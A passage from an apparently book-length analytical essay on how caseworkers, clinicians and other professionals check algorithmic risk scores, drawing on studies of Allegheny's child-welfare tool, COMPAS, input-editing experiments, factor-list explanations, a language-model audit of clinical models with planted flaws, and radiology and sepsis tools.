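Professionals who attribute a surprising score to a particular input are often making only a plausible guess. In Allegheny, one screener attributed a high score to the father being in jail. That might have been the reason, but scoring the family again without that entry would test it.

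### When the record is an opinion

Comparing inputs with records works well for a date of birth, but less well when the record is somebody's judgment. Question 19 asked for an impression, so a clerk checking Rodríguez's data against the coordinator's form would have found a perfect match. The mistake came to light only because the answer could be compared with other evidence, Rodríguez's clean disciplinary record.

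Much of the information in child-welfare files is of this kind. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which caseworkers rate a family's risks from 0 (none) to 5 (high). More than 30 US states adopted it, and agencies have since reused its ratings in more complex models. The study used about 2,000 Washington State cases in which earlier researchers had converted the caseworkers' written notes into numerical codes. The same caseworkers wrote the notes and filled in the forms, so the two should have agreed fairly well.

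The ratings on the form often did not match the case notes. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that item in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27% for economic hardship and 23% for a lack of basic resources, but under 4% for medical evidence of medical neglect. Some ratings were also higher than the notes supported. When the notes indicated that a child's inability to protect itself was not a risk, the form still had a rating of moderate or higher in 45% of cases.

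These percentages measure mismatches between the notes and the ratings, not errors on the form. The two can differ because the caseworker filled them in at different times or because they answer different questions. In the study's example, a caseworker rates sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but writes in the notes that there is no continuing danger because the child's main caregiver has acted to protect the child. The researchers' coding of the notes may have added further differences. Still, the mismatches show that a model given only the ratings can receive a different picture of a family from the one its caseworker wrote down. A user who traces a score back to the form and stops once the numbers match will miss this difference.

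Some items on the form are about the caseworker's relationship with the family. In a statistical model of overall risk, a parent's "cooperation with agency" had the largest positive weight of any item. A worse rating on it was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a high-risk classification. Ratings of cooperation also correlated closely with ratings of parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child. Uncooperative parents may be more dangerous to their children. But a caseworker who finds a parent difficult may mark that parent down on every item, including the overall rating that the model was predicting.

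The person tracing a score may have supplied the doubtful judgment. In a two-year study at a child-welfare agency, Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, observed that caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into the algorithms themselves. These caseworkers can easily spot a typing error but are badly placed to question their own impression of a parent. A colleague who knows the family, or evidence from another source, provides a better check.

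### One wrong score or many?

If correcting an input changes the score, the original score was wrong. The new score is the one the model should have produced, but it may still be a poor prediction. A model that puts too much weight on old referrals will still do so after a screener restores the missing ones.

The number of other wrong scores depends largely on how the error arose. A slip of the pen may have affected only one form. If software fails to link a mother's records whenever her surname changes, many families will have scores that are too low, and an analyst who knows the cause can search for them. In Rodríguez's prison, staff could have listed everyone with a "yes" on question 19 and no recent infractions. They would also have had reason to look for the opposite mistake, because Rodríguez had seen forms from men who had been violent within the past two years but had a "no" and a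 low misconduct score. This suggests that staff interpreted the question differently, which is a bigger problem than one wrong answer.

When the cause is unknown, a random sample of files is a better guide to the overall rate of input errors than a collection of surprising scores, because errors are probably more common among surprising scores than among the rest. Even a random sample can miss errors. If 6% of all files contained them, a sample of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

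Agencies can also lose this evidence by correcting only the decision. At the New Mexico jail, staff overrode about 4.8% of COMPAS classifications, and Severson left those cases out of the main test of the tool's accuracy. That is reasonable for a study of how well people's behavior matched the classifications staff followed. But if staff overrode some classifications because they had noticed wrong inputs, the test excluded the errors they had caught. To use those errors to detect faults, someone would have to record the wrong input and its cause along with the override.

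Tracing a score can also reveal a weakness in the model. According to Rodríguez, changing one answer moved a fellow prisoner's score from 8 to 1, even though his official disciplinary record was a separate input and stayed the same. Whichever answer was right, a staff member's impression had a very large effect on the score.

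## What can a user learn by changing the inputs and running the model again?

Glenn Rodríguez learned how much question 19 could matter because prison staff had reassessed another man and changed only that answer. Someone who can run the model can probe it this way on purpose, by changing an input and running the model again to see how far the score moves. The new value doesn't have to be true, as it would when correcting a wrong record. For example, a screener can check what a family with four earlier referrals would score if it had none.

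Changing the inputs and running the model again doesn't require access to the weights, so it suits people who receive scores from models they can't inspect. It shows what score the model gives for each set of inputs they try. Users usually also want to know whether those scores are justified, which is much harder to learn this way.

### Experiments at the Allegheny hotline

The most detailed account of professionals probing a real tool comes from Allegheny County's hotline, about five years after the tool's launch. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) made two visits and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, who thought aloud as they worked. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors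 make 14 decisions. Because they saw so few decisions, much of their evidence on probing comes from what staff said about their habits.

Staff had learned how to run the tool and view the score, but most knew little about what went into it. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The tool's designers and administrators had withheld the details because they worried that staff who knew them could enter data selectively to get the score they wanted. The county gave its screeners very little information about the model, even though anyone could read the documentation on the web.

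The screeners experimented by researching a family and predicting its score before looking at it. Kawakami and colleagues report that these predictions were often accurate. But an accurate prediction doesn't show which inputs produced the score. Families with many earlier referrals also tend to have more relatives on file and more contact with public services, so a screener who attributes the score to the wrong one of these factors can still predict it accurately.

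Screeners and supervisors also tested the tool more directly by running it without a relative, then running it again with that relative included. The difference between the two scores is the effect of adding that person's records. One screener described a mother with no child-welfare history whose report became an automatic screen-in once the father was added, because he had children with other people who had long histories with the agency.

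Staff couldn't experiment much further, because the tool reads its inputs from the saved referral, and larger changes would have made an official record inaccurate or incomplete. Temporarily leaving out a father shows how much his records affect the score, but a screener who wanted a lower score could also leave him out permanently. Withholding details of how the tool works didn't remove the temptation to adjust the inputs. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data, to keep from raising the score unfairly.

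A screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then took an existing case with an earlier truancy allegation, added new allegations of neglect and of substance abuse by a caregiver, and ran the model again. To the screener's surprise, the score went up. This single run showed that allegations can affect the score, but it couldn't separate the effects of the two new ones.

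One supervisor ran the tool several times with no apparent change of input and saw the score change, in one instance from 14 to 7. Kawakami and colleagues don't identify a cause. The second version of the tool added up fixed weights, and such a model always gives the same score for the same inputs. If the version in use worked the same way, something the supervisor didn't see must have changed. For example, new records might have arrived from another agency between runs, or the matching software might have linked a relative to a different identity number. Experiences like this led some staff to see the tool as oversensitive or unreliable.

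### How accurate were the staff's beliefs?

Kawakami and colleagues compared what staff believed with the tool's documentation.

| What staff believed | What the documentation says |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but the number of children has a negative weight |
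| Welfare records raise the score | Out of date: the county removed them in November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong since 2018 |

The screeners did well for people without a manual, and their mistakes are understandable. Reports with more children often name more adults, and the adults' records can raise the score by more than the extra children lower it. A screener who saw only the total score would have little reason to suspect that the number of children had a negative weight. The belief about welfare records had once been true. What people learn by probing applies to the version they probed, and they can't count on noticing when a developer removes an input.

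The comparison has weaknesses too. Kawakami and colleagues describe small weights for particular diagnoses, but Vaithianathan and colleagues describe only two behavioral-health inputs in the second version, whether each person had ever received such services and how long ago. The county was using a third version by the time of the visits. Some of the weights in the comparison may therefore have been as outdated as the staff's beliefs about welfare. The comparison also covers only the direction of each effect, and Kawakami and colleagues note that it remains unclear how well staff judged the size.

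Staff used these beliefs to decide when to go against a score. The screener who linked a high score to a father in jail thought the tool should not have counted him, because he had no contact with the child. Even if removing him from the inputs had lowered the score, that would not have shown that the child was safe. Staff judged the child's safety from what they knew about the family, including the lack of any other sign of immediate danger, and overrode the score.

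However, staff had to justify in writing any decision to screen out a mandatory screen-in, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody had told staff what rate was acceptable, but several felt they had overridden the score too often in some months. Some said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. A screener could therefore still recommend an investigation after changing the inputs and learning that an absent relative explained the high score.

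### Why one change at a time can mislead

Even a properly run experiment can mislead. In the invented model, a family with four earlier referrals, an adult with a criminal record and no child under three has a risk of 31%. Without the adult, the sum falls from −0.8 to −1.8 and the risk falls to 14%. A screener might wrongly conclude that an adult with a record adds about 17 percentage points to any family's risk.

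Suppose another family is the same except that it also has a child under three. Its risk is 69%, and removing the adult lowers it to 25%, a drop of 44 points. The first experiment could not have revealed this, because the model adds the extra 0.9 only when a family has both a criminal record and a small child.

| | No child under three | Child under three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the adult | 14% (−1.8) | 25% (−1.1) |
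| With the adult | 31% (−0.8) | 69% (0.8) |

The numbers in brackets are log-odds, which are better for comparing the two effects. Part of the gap between 17 and 44 points comes from the percentage scale, because the same change in log-odds changes the percentage most near 50%. Without the model's extra weight of 0.9, removing the adult would still lower the second family's risk by about 23 points, from 48% to 25%. In log-odds, the two effects differ by exactly 0.9, so a user can recover the extra weight from four runs.

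That works only for someone who knows which two inputs to test together, and 126 inputs make 7,875 possible pairs. A model that only adds up separate weights is easier to probe, since each input has the same effect on the log-odds of every case. The second Allegheny version was such a model, but its users saw only the highest rank of any child on the report, not log-odds. An edit could lower one child's risk considerably and leave the number on the screen unchanged because that number was a sibling's. About 28% of referrals got a protocol label instead of a number, and on those, users would not have seen a fall from 20 to 18.

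Changing one input at a time can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the score if an adult has a jail record, a court record, or both. If the adult has both, deleting only one doesn't change the score. A user who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, although deleting both would lower the score.

### Linked inputs and impossible families

Many inputs can't change in real life without others changing too. For example, the inputs to the second version of Allegheny's model include both the number and the percentage of months a parent spent in the county jail during the past year. A user who edited only one of them could create a parent who spent six months of the year in jail and also 0% of it. The model would still produce a score, but its builders set the weights using real families, none of which looked like this, so the user would learn little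 about how the model scores real families.

Removing a relative from the report avoids such contradictions but changes many inputs at once. Removing a father can alter the number of parents in his age group, the months that parents have spent in jail, the number of past child-welfare cases and the record of behavioral-health services. If he is also the alleged perpetrator, removing him changes the inputs for both roles. If he is the only parent listed, it also switches on an input for reports that name no parent. A screener who sees the score fall from 16 to 11 has measured the combined effect of these changes and can't attribute the drop to the father's time in jail.

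Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, propose a way to test only changes that could really happen. The user first specifies which inputs can change, in which direction, and which must change together. In their example, a model detects automated accounts on a social platform, and an account that posts more often may also post more links. A program then draws random combinations of changes that obey these rules, runs the model on each one and counts how often the output reaches a chosen target, such as loan approval.

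Their statistics also show that a handful of attempts establishes little. Suppose a user tries ten realistic changes, picked at random, and none brings the score below some threshold. At the usual 95% confidence level, the user can conclude only that at most 26% of realistic changes would do so. To get that figure below 1%, the user would need to try 299 changes without any bringing the score below the threshold. Few caseworkers have time for 299 runs, though a program can do them quickly. The result also depends on the user's rules for which changes are realistic, so Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under different rules when people disagree about them.

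Because scores can be unstable, as the supervisor's was, a user can take the much quicker precaution of running the model at least twice before changing any inputs. If the score can move by seven points when the inputs stay the same, a five-point drop after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit. If scores vary from run to run, the user has to run both the original and the edited case repeatedly and compare the averages.

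Another way to avoid impossible cases is to compare two real ones. Fraud analysts often do this when a model gives similar payments very different scores. Dou and Cao (2026) partly automated the comparison in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*. For each payment, their program finds the ten most similar past payments whose scores differ from that payment's by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates how much each input contributed to each score, and a language model writes up the differences.

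The choice of comparison cases mattered a great deal. One payment had a score of 0.93, and the question was why it differed from the scores of similar payments. A language model working without the program compared it with payments that scored about the same and named the amount as the strongest factor, which helps explain only why the score was high. The program chose payments with an average score of 0.38. The amount had raised their scores too, so it couldn't account for much of the gap. The main difference was the customer's average spending over the past day and week.

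The language model met the 0.2 requirement in only 16 of 900 runs without the program, and in all 900 runs with it. The researchers set that requirement themselves and only the program contained it, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. The payments were simulated, and Dou and Cao did not test whether analysts found the results useful. When a user compares two real cases instead of editing one input, the payments usually differ in several ways at once, so the user depends on a calculation to divide the gap in scores among those differences.

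### Do what-if tools help people find faults?

Software that lets people edit a case and see the new result is often called a what-if tool. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes one that also searches automatically for similar cases with a different result. Its developers built it for machine-learning practitioners and said an important next step was to make it require less expertise. Several Allegheny staff wanted a similar tool. One screener wanted to remove facts from a case and ask "what kind of score would this person get?"

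Many of these tools have the same weakness as one-at-a-time testing. *PRAXA* (2025), a review of 141 publications on what-if analysis, found that existing systems are largely limited to single steps, although users reason in several steps. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image-recognition models, 12 participants found edited inputs confusing, and 11 had trouble working out cause and effect because the inputs depended on one another. Participants still used the edits to clear up confusion about static explanations.

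*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) is one of the few studies that measure whether such a tool helps people notice wrong predictions. Eleven physicians and three medical students looked at recordings of single heartbeats, each labeled by a model as normal or one of three abnormal types. The model was right 98% of the time overall but only about 70% of the time on the two rarest types. Participants used three displays: one that highlighted the parts of the beat that most affected the model's prediction, one that showed similar beats from the model's training data, and one that added an editor for stretching or flattening the beat. Each display came with 12 beats, four of which the model had mislabeled.

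| Display | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highlighted parts | 64% | 73% |
| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and the editor | 67% | 50% |

The editor made no visible difference to how often people accepted wrong predictions. Fourteen people judged four wrong predictions with each display, so the gap between 48% and 50% is about one judgment out of 56. The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Participants always saw the editor last and together with the similar beats, so the study can't show how it would perform alone. Participants who declined to agree with a wrong prediction had not necessarily found the fault, since they often just wanted more information.

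Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test a specific idea. One suspected that the model had classified a beat as "ventricular", one of the abnormal types, because it was narrow. The participant stretched the beat, saw the model's output shift toward normal, and became more confident that the beat was ventricular. But the experiment only confirmed a guess about the model, and the output would have shifted in the same way whether narrowness was a good or a bad reason for the classification. Another participant said that the main spike in a ventricular beat should be broad, which is also the textbook rule, though the two participants may have meant different parts of the beat.

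Six participants made small edits to the inputs to see whether the answer stayed the same. This check is sensible because an answer that flips after a trivial change deserves little trust. A stable answer is weaker evidence that the model is reliable, since a model that gave every patient the same answer would also be perfectly stable.

Five participants couldn't make sense of some results. When they edited a beat to look more like one of the abnormal types, the model's prediction moved toward normal. The model had probably been trained on too few abnormal beats to learn the differences. The participants rightly relied on it less after that, though they didn't know why it was failing. The medical students often didn't use the editor because they couldn't think of anything to test, so professionals may need to know their subject well before editing inputs helps them much.

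Larger experiments are not much more encouraging. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports randomized experiments on three tasks in which interactive explanations made people see the model's help as more useful but did little to improve their decisions. The interactive features may also have reinforced people's existing biases. This is a plausible risk whenever users choose which inputs to change, since they can stop at the first result that supports what they already believe.

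### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much a tireless user could find by probing alone. They planted flaws in models and asked a language model to look for them. Using records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial in the 1990s, they trained eight models. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. The models were of four kinds, from a simple regression to a neural network, and each used 25 facts recorded when the patient joined the trial.

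Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, for a total of 32 models including the originals. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, turning a risk of 20%, for example, into about 8%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that the factor appeared to protect patients. The third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

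The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only invent patients, send them to a model and receive the log-odds. It could not see inside the models or look at any patient's outcome. It was told to look for problems of these three kinds, but not that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each model three times, and the typical audit took 16 minutes.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. Each model was audited three times and the three audits always agreed, so the result is better described as 23 flaws found out of 24. The missed flaw was the smallest of the reversals. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to search for flaws, and it found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. Neither result shows how well probing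 works when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect, which is the usual situation for a professional with a doubtful score.

The language model also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 655 of them, or 60%, failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, most kinds of problem had to appear in the model's average behavior with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Of the failures, 412 described something that was in the model but smaller than that. Nearly all of these were small jumps in the risk estimates of models built from decision trees. Such models sort patients with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 70, so their estimates naturally change in jumps. The median jump was 0.15 in log-odds, enough to move a risk of 20% to between 22% and 23%. Another 79 reports were true for at least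 5% of patients but not on average. The checks found no trace of the problems described in the remaining 164, which were 15% of all checkable reports.

So most of the failed reports accurately described features too minor to matter, but sorting through them is still a lot of work for a user. Audits of models without a planted flaw produced about 17 reports each, compared with 10 for models with one, and 21 of the 24 audits of unflawed models listed at least one problem. The order of the list helped when a model had a planted flaw, because that flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But the first problem listed for an unflawed model usually failed the check. A user can check any report with a few more queries, without waiting for outcomes, and should do so before believing it.

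The audit shows that large flaws of these kinds can be found from the outside, but it doesn't show that Allegheny's screeners could have found them. The language model received exact log-odds and could invent any patient and send many at once. The screeners had only a rank from 1 to 20 and could safely make only a few edits to an official record.

### From the model to the people it describes

Liu and Yang also tested whether what the language model learned about the models was true of patients. They asked it to list relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, and it listed 601 for the eight unflawed models. They then checked these against patients who had joined the trial later and whose records were not used to train the models. Only 68 of the relationships (11%) held in these patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

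The language model's descriptions reproduced the models' predictions very closely, so it had not simply misread them. The models performed reasonably well, with AUCs of about 0.79, and all 17 well-established relationships that Liu and Yang tested held up in the later patients. But flexible models also pick up accidental patterns from the data used to build them, and an accurate description of a model includes those patterns. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed a test on the original patients, the share that held up rose to 33%. A simple statistical search of the data without a language model did about as well after the same test, at 30%.

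Changing the inputs doesn't reveal some faults. The planted flaws stood out because they made a model inconsistent with itself or with medical knowledge. Suppose the builders of the invented child-welfare model had started the sum at −4.0 when −3.0 was correct. The family at 31% would then get 14%, and every other family's risk would also be too low. But removing an adult with a record from the inputs would change each family's log-odds by the same amount as before, and every other input would also have its expected effect. A screener could find the mistake only by comparing the predicted risks with the actual rate of removals.

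Changing the inputs also doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the family's circumstances. Deleting the adult lowers the second family's score from 69% to 25%. But 25% is the model's estimate for families that never had such an adult on the report, and they may differ from this one in many ways that the model doesn't record. If the caseworker persuades the adult to move out, the danger to the child might fall by that much, by less, or not at all.

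## Does an explanation of how the score was produced help?

A professional can also check a score by asking how the model produced it. A good explanation can quickly expose certain faults. But in a large set of experiments, people who could see a model's workings were no better at catching its large mistakes than people who couldn't, and were sometimes worse.

People who ask how a score was produced may want different things. Some want a description of the data and method, which covers the outcome the model predicts, the inputs it uses and the past cases its builders fitted it to. For example, a screener can learn from the public documentation of Allegheny's tool that the model predicts removal by a court, which isn't the same as harm, but not that the software has lost a particular family's referrals.

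Others want to know why a particular family got its score. They are usually given a factor list, which shows the inputs that raised or lowered that score and how much each one changed it.

Others would rather ask a person. A colleague who knows the system can answer questions that the documentation doesn't cover, such as whether the software found the records under a mother's maiden name, but only if they have access to that information. In Douglas County, someone in the meeting could usually explain what a score meant, but nobody there could see the weights.

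### How a factor list is calculated

For an additive model, which only adds up separate weights, each input's contribution can be calculated exactly. The invented child-welfare model is additive without its last line, which adds 0.9 for families with both a criminal record and a small child. Each input's contribution is then its weight times the difference between the family's value and a comparison value, which the designer of the list has to choose. Suppose the average family has two earlier referrals, 20% of families have an adult with a record, and 30% have a child under three. For the family with four referrals, a record and no small child, two reasonable choices of comparison values give different lists.

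| Input | Compared with a family with none of the features | Compared with the average family |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four earlier referrals | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Adult with a criminal record | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| No child under three | 0 | −0.21 |
| Starting point | −3.0 | −1.99 |
| Sum (log-odds) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both lists are exact, but referrals are the biggest factor in one and the criminal record is the biggest in the other. So "the main reason for the score" depends partly on a choice the user may never hear about.

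The choice also affects which errors a user can spot. If the software lost all four referrals, the first list would give referrals a contribution of zero, and a display of the main factors would probably leave them out. The second list would show −0.6 for having no referrals, and a screener who knew of four would have a good chance of noticing the error.

Once the last line of the model is restored, dividing the score among the inputs requires a convention. Suppose the family also has a child under three, which brings its risk to 69%. The extra 0.9 comes from the record and the small child together, so it belongs to neither alone. A popular method called SHAP divides it using a rule from game theory, which adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's effect. The record adds 1.0 if it comes before the small child and 1.9 if it comes after, so its contribution is 1.45. By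 the same reasoning, the small child's contribution is 1.15. Without the adult, the log-odds would fall by 1.9, not by the 1.45 that a user might expect from the explanation.

With 126 inputs there are too many orders to try them all, so programs usually try a sample or take other shortcuts, and the result is approximate. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. The factor list describes the simple model, which may match the original model poorly.

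Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) point out in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that such methods show how important each input was but not how the model used it, so even an exact list is incomplete. In an example based on theirs, a model's predicted risk is lowest at age 50 and rises for younger and older patients. Age could then add the same amount to the scores of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. A user who saw only the older patient's list would probably conclude that risk always rises with age.

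A faithful list can also accompany a wrong score, because it describes the model and not the family. Merry and colleagues write that "a model can be inherently explainable but wrong". If the builders had given a criminal record a weight of 2.0 when 1.0 fitted the data, an exact list would show +2.0, and a caseworker could not tell that the number should be +1.0. The list also can't include a fact that the model never received, such as an adult moving out last month.

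### What an explanation can expose

Explanations are most useful when the user has reason to think one of the factors is wrong. Glenn Rodríguez already knew that the answer to question 19 on his form was wrong, but he had to compare his form with other prisoners' forms to work out that the question mattered. A list of factors with that answer at the top would have shown him this immediately.

An explanation can also reveal a target mismatch that accuracy tests miss. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients who also had asthma a lower risk than patients with pneumonia alone. This was accurate for past patients, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better. But a doctor deciding who needs intensive care has to know how dangerous the illness would be without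 it. Tests against the same hospitals' records would not have revealed this problem. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for a low score would have known to question the score.

Some factors are unacceptable even if they improve predictions. For example, a court may need to know whether a score depends on race. A list of the factors used can show that it does, but the absence of race from the list doesn't rule it out, because other inputs can correlate with race, as some of Allegheny's do.

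Some philosophers want explanations for reasons beyond catching faults. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can decide whether to keep or change their own judgment, and improve their practice in the process. This is a good reason to want explanations if the people who get them do engage critically, which experiments can test.

### Do people catch mistakes when they can see the weights?

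*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people. They provide the best evidence I would expect a designer to look for.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited members of the public online and asked them to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. They presented the study at a conference in 2021, and its design is still unusually clean.

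Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the weights. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including about 250 who got no model. After practicing on ten apartments, participants estimated the prices of ten ordinary ones and then two odd ones. One odd apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the same model priced it at about $1.5 million.

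People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights followed theirs. People with a model did better than people without one, but would have done better still by copying it.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The gap, estimated from the published statistics, was roughly $37,000, or about 2% of the model's price, so the harm was modest. The two groups did not clearly differ on the two-bathroom apartment. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

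The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In a fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. The warning led people to correct the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference among those who got it.

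Anyone who saw the weights could have worked out that the model would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms, because each bathroom added $350,000. The researchers used the weights this way when they designed the odd apartments. They were looking for a weakness in the model and had time to think, while the participants were estimating one price after another. Weights may therefore help an analyst find faults in a model even if they don't help a busy user correct individual estimates.

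The test of large mistakes used only a few unusual apartments, and the participants received a flat fee and were not professionals. An estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom at once. The third experiment resembles the routine in Douglas County, where teams decided before they opened the score, so showing the weights to those teams might do less harm. But even in that experiment, seeing the weights didn't help people catch the mistakes.

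### Does it help to tell people about a model's limits?

A developer could instead explain where a model tends to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 British adults. Each person looked at 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the image areas that most influenced the prediction.

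Each group got a different introduction. One group saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction a lot.

Compared with the introduction without examples, this warning had some effect on people's ratings of individual predictions, but the results depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. It had no reliable effect on people's answers to a general questionnaire about trust. It didn't seem to matter whether the examples were confident or unconfident. People's trust also didn't come to match the model's accuracy better over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, since they didn't learn which predictions were correct.

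Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the model's measured performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But measured performance itself differed between the sets, so the distance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had given the same rating. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings alone.

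The study also measured trust and estimates of accuracy, not whether anyone rejected a wrong prediction, so it can't show how often a warning during training would prevent a mistake. It gives little reason, though, to expect that such a warning will be enough.

### Radiologists with unexplained results

Professionals sometimes manage without an explanation by checking the result against other evidence. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed this at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

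Each department had its own AI tool. One marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of a child's bones from an x-ray of the hand. The radiologists were in a similar position to a caseworker with a risk score, although these outputs weren't risk scores. They formed their own opinion first, then opened the tool's result, which came without reasons. In all three departments, the result differed from their opinion in most of the cases observed.

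The lung radiologists investigated these differences by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through the neighboring slices of the scan, adjusting the contrast and looking at older scans. The tool marked three areas that one radiologist hadn't flagged. He examined each one, added two to his findings and rejected the third. He still didn't know why the tool had marked them, but he had a reason for each decision.

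The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. Each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending under three minutes per case, and years of checking unhelpful marks had convinced them that the tool added little.

The radiologists in the bone-age department tried to understand the tool's results but had little information to help them. They compared one x-ray with a textbook of standard images at one-year intervals, while the tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, and the tool estimated close to 10. She compared the same x-ray with the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

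Lebovitz and colleagues suggest several reasons why only the lung department regularly reconciled the two opinions. Its radiologists worried about missing nodules and thought the tool detected things they didn't. They were willing to spend extra time on the tool's results, and they could re-examine a CT scan in many ways. The breast department had much less time per patient, and the bone-age department had only one image. Because the three departments differed in so many ways, the study can't show which reason mattered most.

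The study also can't show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses, because the researchers didn't have full information on what later happened to patients. A radiologist who carefully examines a false mark may still accept it, but at least has a chance to discover that it is false, unlike one who ignores every mark.

An explanation might have helped the bone-age radiologists, who wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers. The developers could have produced maps of the areas that most influenced each result, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. A map centered on the wrist would have given the radiologists a reason to doubt the result, but it wouldn't have shown how the tool got from the wrist to 11 years and 8 months.

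Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations may make this kind of checking possible but don't guarantee it. Reading an explanation also takes time, and the breast radiologists had the least to spare.

### Proof that it works instead of reasons

The developers of Sepsis Watch, a warning tool at Duke University Hospital, decided to seek trust without explaining its scores. They called the model "totally uninterpretable". The tool used laboratory results, vital signs and medications to sort patients into four levels of risk for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours and that no single test confirms.

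Elish worked with the team before the launch and drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. She describes how the team tried to win acceptance from emergency staff, but not whether those staff later trusted or used the tool.

The team involved doctors, nurses and the hospital's IT department early, and presented the tool as support for existing treatment guidelines. They also tested the model on records they hadn't used to build it, published the results, and ran the tool silently in the hospital before anyone acted on its warnings. Managers found statistics persuasive, while frontline clinicians responded more to individual cases, partly because they could recognize an oversight they might have made themselves.

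The staff had good reason to be wary. Nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier, less precise warning system at Duke. Staff would often have dismissed alerts from another tool that produced many false alarms, however well anyone explained them.

Sepsis suits this approach because its treatment is fairly standard once doctors have diagnosed it, and doesn't depend on how it developed. But in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can't pump enough blood, the right treatment depends on the cause, so a warning without an explanation is less useful. A child-welfare score without an explanation is also less useful if the caseworker has to decide what kind of help a family needs.

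Test results are better grounds for trusting a system than a plausible explanation, since they show how often it is right. But they apply only where the developers tested it. One of the project's leaders told Elish that the evidence covered the first episode of sepsis in patients admitted to Duke's main hospital, before any transfer to intensive care, and that other hospitals would need new tests. A nurse also can't tell from good average results whether the warning about one patient is false. Some of the trust came from relationships and Duke's reputation, which could make staff accept a bad tool as well as a good one.

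### What people can demand by law

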